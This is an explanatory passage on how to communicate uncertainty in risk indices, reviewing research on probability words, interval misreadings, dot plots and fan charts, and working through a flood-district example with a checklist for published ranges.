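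Earlier studies had more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as the opposite. A 2025 review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describes the effect of verbal caveats on trust as relatively small and notes that people may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. An analyst who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to understate uncertainty.

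### What readers think "very likely" means

Many organisations use probability words instead of numbers. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "unlikely" means a probability below 33 per cent and "very likely" one above 90 per cent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 24 countries and 17 languages that tested how the public reads these words. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

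In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, only 27 per cent read the words as the IPCC meant them, and 40 per cent did when the sentence included the numbers. The numbers also brought readings in different languages closer together, which is useful because *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers depart much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers do.

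Most people missed the intended meaning even when they were shown the number. One researcher thought that people's opinions influenced their interpretation. The definitions may also contribute, because the IPCC reserves "very likely" and "very unlikely" for more extreme probabilities than most people do. Budescu's team derived new definitions from how Americans use the words in daily life and tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40 per cent of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends changing the definitions and always printing a numerical range beside the word.

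N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, saw no need to change terms such as "very likely". He told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". This is weak evidence, because one official can read "very likely" as 70 per cent and another as 95 per cent without either noticing the difference.

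For the example district, such words would be too vague even if everyone read them correctly. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10 per cent. That includes both 1.3 per cent, at which the officials should reject the €3 million pumps, and 5.2 per cent, at which they should buy them.

### Common misreadings

Readers may take the ends of a range as limits that the true value cannot pass, and careless wording encourages this. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues labelled the ends of a 95 per cent range "minimum" and "maximum". The text kept readers' trust, but it wrongly implied that the true value could not lie outside the range.

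Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested whether a margin of error helps people see how large or small an effect might be. They analysed answers from 995 people in the United States and Norway who had read about a trial of whether wearing glasses prevents Covid-19. Of those who saw a margin of error, 21 to 36 per cent, depending on the version, chose the right description of the possible effect from four options, compared with at most 4 per cent of those who did not see one. The margin helped, but most people who saw it still chose wrongly. An analyst can be more direct by stating the chance of a value outside the range, for example that the district has a one-in-20 chance of an index above 66.

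Another mistake is to treat all values inside the range as equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students ranges for a town's yearly rainfall. One text gave an average of 30 inches and a 95 per cent chance that a year's rainfall would be within 12 inches of it. The students then estimated the chance of it being within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The chance of being within 6 inches is 68 per cent if rainfall follows a bell curve, but only about half if all values are equally likely.

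Each student saw four ranges with different nominal levels, all based on the same bell curve:

| Nominal level of the range | Students whose answers best fitted "all values equally likely" |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 94 of 194 |
| 90 per cent | 85 |
| 75 per cent | 48 |
| 60 per cent | 32 |

These counts are rough, because each classification depends on only three answers. Other researchers found the mistake less common. In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, people's estimates closely followed a bell curve. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that readers assume widely different distributions, but more assume a roughly normal one when the text includes a best estimate.

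Printing a narrower range beside the usual one should also help. The district's index has a 90 per cent range of 46 to 66 and a 50 per cent range of 52 to 60, which together show that values near 56 are the most likely. If the analysts know only the limits, they should say so, because readers who assume a bell curve would be wrong.

Readers can also mistake a robustness range for a forecast. None of these experiments tested for this mistake, but people make similar ones with weather forecasts. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that some people read a range of possible temperatures as the change in temperature over the day. The mistake disappeared when the forecast had no graphic.

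When auditors call the range around an index rank a confidence interval, readers can mistake it for a forecast. The audit of Oxfam's index, for example, gives Georgia a range of 74th to 144th, which a minister could read as a warning that the country might fall to 144th next year. A label such as "this year's rank under other weights and methods" would make that mistake less likely.

### Dots, error bars and fans

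A quantile dot plot cuts a distribution into equally likely slices and draws one dot for each. With 50 dots, each dot stands for a 2 per cent chance, so readers can find a probability by counting the dots. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed these plots to show bus arrival times on small phone screens. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times as much with a smooth density curve as with dots.

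*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether quantile dotplots also lead to better decisions. Its 408 participants each decided 40 times when to leave for a bus. They earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost them for waiting at the stop, and the coins counted towards their pay. After each decision, they learned whether they had caught the bus.

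By the end, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97 per cent of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single arrival time. Their choices were more consistent too. A curve showing the chance that the bus would arrive after each minute worked nearly as well, while range bars and density curves did worse. Text that gave an arrival time with a 60 or 99 per cent chance did nearly as well, but text with an 85 per cent chance was little better than no uncertainty information.

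That pattern makes sense because different decisions depend on different parts of the distribution. A city that needs the 80th percentile for its reserve cannot read it from a 90 per cent range but can find it by counting dots. However, the bus riders had 40 attempts with immediate feedback, which officials rarely get when they decide on a flood barrier.

Dots also show rare outcomes poorly. If each dot sits in the middle of its slice, the highest of 20 dots for the district's index is at about 68, and readers would see no chance of exceeding 70. With 50 dots, the highest is just above 70, so the chance looks like 2 per cent instead of 1.3. The analysts should therefore print the probability of exceeding 70 beside the plot.

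Error bars are simple to read, but the review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) warns that they can draw too much attention to the values inside the bar. It also cites a finding that bars showing a 95 per cent confidence interval can mislead more than bars showing the range of individual outcomes. For example, a short confidence interval around a district's average yearly flood damage could make the district look safe from a disastrous year.

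Animated plots avoid this by showing one possible outcome after another. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) compared them with error bars and other static charts, and found that the animations helped untrained people recognise trends. However, a printed report cannot include an animation. The best display for estimating a quantity also may not be the best for making a decision, so *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested range bars, animations, density curves and dot plots on both tasks.

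A fan chart shades bands around a central line, usually a forecast over time. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) reviews an experiment in which people made shipping decisions using forecasts of ice thickness. Fan charts, box plots, bundles of possible lines and a plain sentence such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick" led to similar decisions, although the bundles of lines made the forecast seem more uncertain. The review also describes hurricane maps on which the area of possible paths widens over time, which viewers mistook for a sign that the storm would do more damage later.

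Index publishers also often use maps. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) reports that there is little research on how showing uncertainty on a map affects trust. In a test of the former US terrorism alert scale, 58 per cent of people ranked the colours by threat in a different order from the official one, so lighter and darker shades of one colour are safer. In one study of tornado maps, colours showing the probability prompted more protective action than a plain warning area only where the probability was above 50 per cent. The pumps are worth buying at a probability of 3 per cent, so a coloured map alone is unlikely to draw attention to the risks that matter here.

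### How officials read evidence

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to imprecise estimates and unrepresentative samples, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence. More professionalised politicians did no better. Officials may therefore be least careful about data quality when an index gives a dramatic result.

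Publishers can test whether their readers notice the width of a range. *How Do Policymakers Update*, by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, describes a suitable method. The researchers ask policymakers how likely they consider various effects of a programme, show them results with confidence intervals of randomly varied width, and then ask again. Policymakers who notice the width should change their estimates less after seeing a wide interval than after a narrow one.

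### Matching the statement to the knowledge

Clear wording does not help if analysts state more than they know. In 2005 the climate researchers Milind Kandlikar, James Risbey and Suraje Dessai proposed a set of statement types for the IPCC, ordered from most to least precise. Analysts start with the most precise type and move to the next whenever they cannot defend it, explaining why.

| Form of statement | What the analysts must be able to defend | Example for the district |
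|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | The 5th and 95th percentiles and the shape of the curve | The index follows a bell curve with a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 6.3 |
| Bounds | The 5th and 95th percentiles only | The index has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 46 and 66 |
| Order of magnitude | A rough size that holds under other reasonable assumptions | A severe flood would cost tens of millions of euros |
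| Expected direction | Clearly stronger arguments for one direction | Building on the flood plain will raise the index |
| Ambiguous direction | Plausible arguments both ways | A dam could lower the risk by holding back floods, or raise it because it might fail |
| Effective ignorance | Only weak arguments for any answer | Nobody can say how vulnerable the district will be in a century |

The three researchers applied the ladder to an IPCC chart of influences on the climate. They thought the effect of greenhouse gases warranted a full distribution. Mineral dust might warm or cool the planet, so they put it under "ambiguous direction", although the chart gave it a numerical range that looked like firm bounds.

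They also objected to stating a probability together with a separate level of confidence, as the IPCC does. In their view, it makes no sense to call rain 99 per cent likely and then admit to very low confidence in that figure. The objection is convincing for extreme probabilities but less so for moderate ones. An engineer who cannot choose between two flood models may give each a 50 per cent chance and reasonably add that next year's data could change those figures.

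The lower steps do not overstate what is known, but they are harder to use. "Building on the flood plain will raise the index" does not help an official decide whether to spend €3 million. But bounds are sometimes enough, as they were for rejecting pumps that would cost €8 million a year.

### A checklist for a published range

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a range. In the example below, the analysts estimated all three scores with help from experts.

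| What to report | Example for the district |
|---|---|
| What the analysts varied | The scores for hazard, exposure and vulnerability |
| How widely, and on what evidence | Standard deviations of 10, 8 and 15 points, from expert estimates checked with test questions |
| What they held fixed | The choice of indicators, the official weights and the weighted sum |
| Which dependence they assumed | Independent errors, with a second simulation at correlations of 0.5 |
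| What the percentage means | The share of runs, which is a probability about the district only if the estimates and the assumed dependence are sound |
| What could change the decision | A correlation above about 0.23, which makes the pumps worth buying |

Publishers sometimes don't explain why the input ranges are as wide as they are, as in the maritime index. For the last item, analysts need to find out what the officials are deciding before they write the summary. If the index has no specific use, analysts can instead give the chance that it crosses each published threshold.

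### Two statements about the same district

A bad summary of the district's results might read:

> The district's risk score is between 46 and 66 with 90 per cent confidence, safely below the danger level of 70.

A better one would be:

> The best estimate of the district's risk index is 56. If errors in the three scores are unrelated, the index has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 46 and 66 and a 1.3 per cent chance of being above 70. If the errors tend to go together (a correlation of 0.5), the range is 42 to 70 and the chance of exceeding 70 is 5.2 per cent. The pumps are worth their price if the chance of exceeding 70 is above 3 per cent. All these figures depend on expert estimates and use the official weights. Changing each weight by up to 0.1 could move the best estimate to between 53 and 59.

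The numbers in the bad statement are correct, but "safely" implies that the index cannot exceed 66, when it does so in about one run in 20. The statement also omits the assumption that the errors are independent, and the decision about the pumps depends on that assumption. "Confidence" could mean several things, and a reader cannot tell whether the range comes from uncertain data or from different weights.

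The better statement separates the weights from the uncertain data, but it is long for a busy official. A one-sentence version could read: "The chance of exceeding 70 is roughly 1 to 5 per cent, depending on how closely the errors are related, and the pumps are worth buying if that chance is above 3 per cent."

### Selective quotation and delay

Some officials worry that a range lets each side quote the end it prefers. Opponents of the pumps could cite an index of 46 and supporters 66. *Seeing what you want to see* provides some evidence for this concern. In two studies, people's worldviews affected which values inside a range they considered likely, even after allowing for their skill with numbers. The effect was weaker when the text made the correct interpretation clear.

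Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a related effect in an experiment on migration figures. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected their trust no differently from other people's. The two results are compatible, because people can trust a figure and still interpret its range in a way that suits their views.

People can also use a single number selectively, as President Trump did with the Global Health Security Index. Analysts can make selective quotation harder by putting the best estimate, the range and the chance of crossing the threshold in the same sentence.

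Officials may also use uncertainty as an excuse to wait. Experiments on weather forecasts provide some evidence against this, but not enough to rule it out in politics. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, people who saw a range of temperatures were more decisive than those who saw a single figure, and better at recognising unreliable forecasts. Those participants had nothing to gain from putting off the decision, whereas an official who delays a flood barrier saves money this year and may have left office before the next flood.

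When officials want to wait for better data, analysts can state what a delay would cost. If the district's average hazard is 70, a year without rented pumps costs €4.7 million more on average than a year with them. If the average is 50, waiting saves €2.9 million. If the summary includes both figures, officials who still want to wait have to explain why they think the lower average is likely enough to justify the risk.
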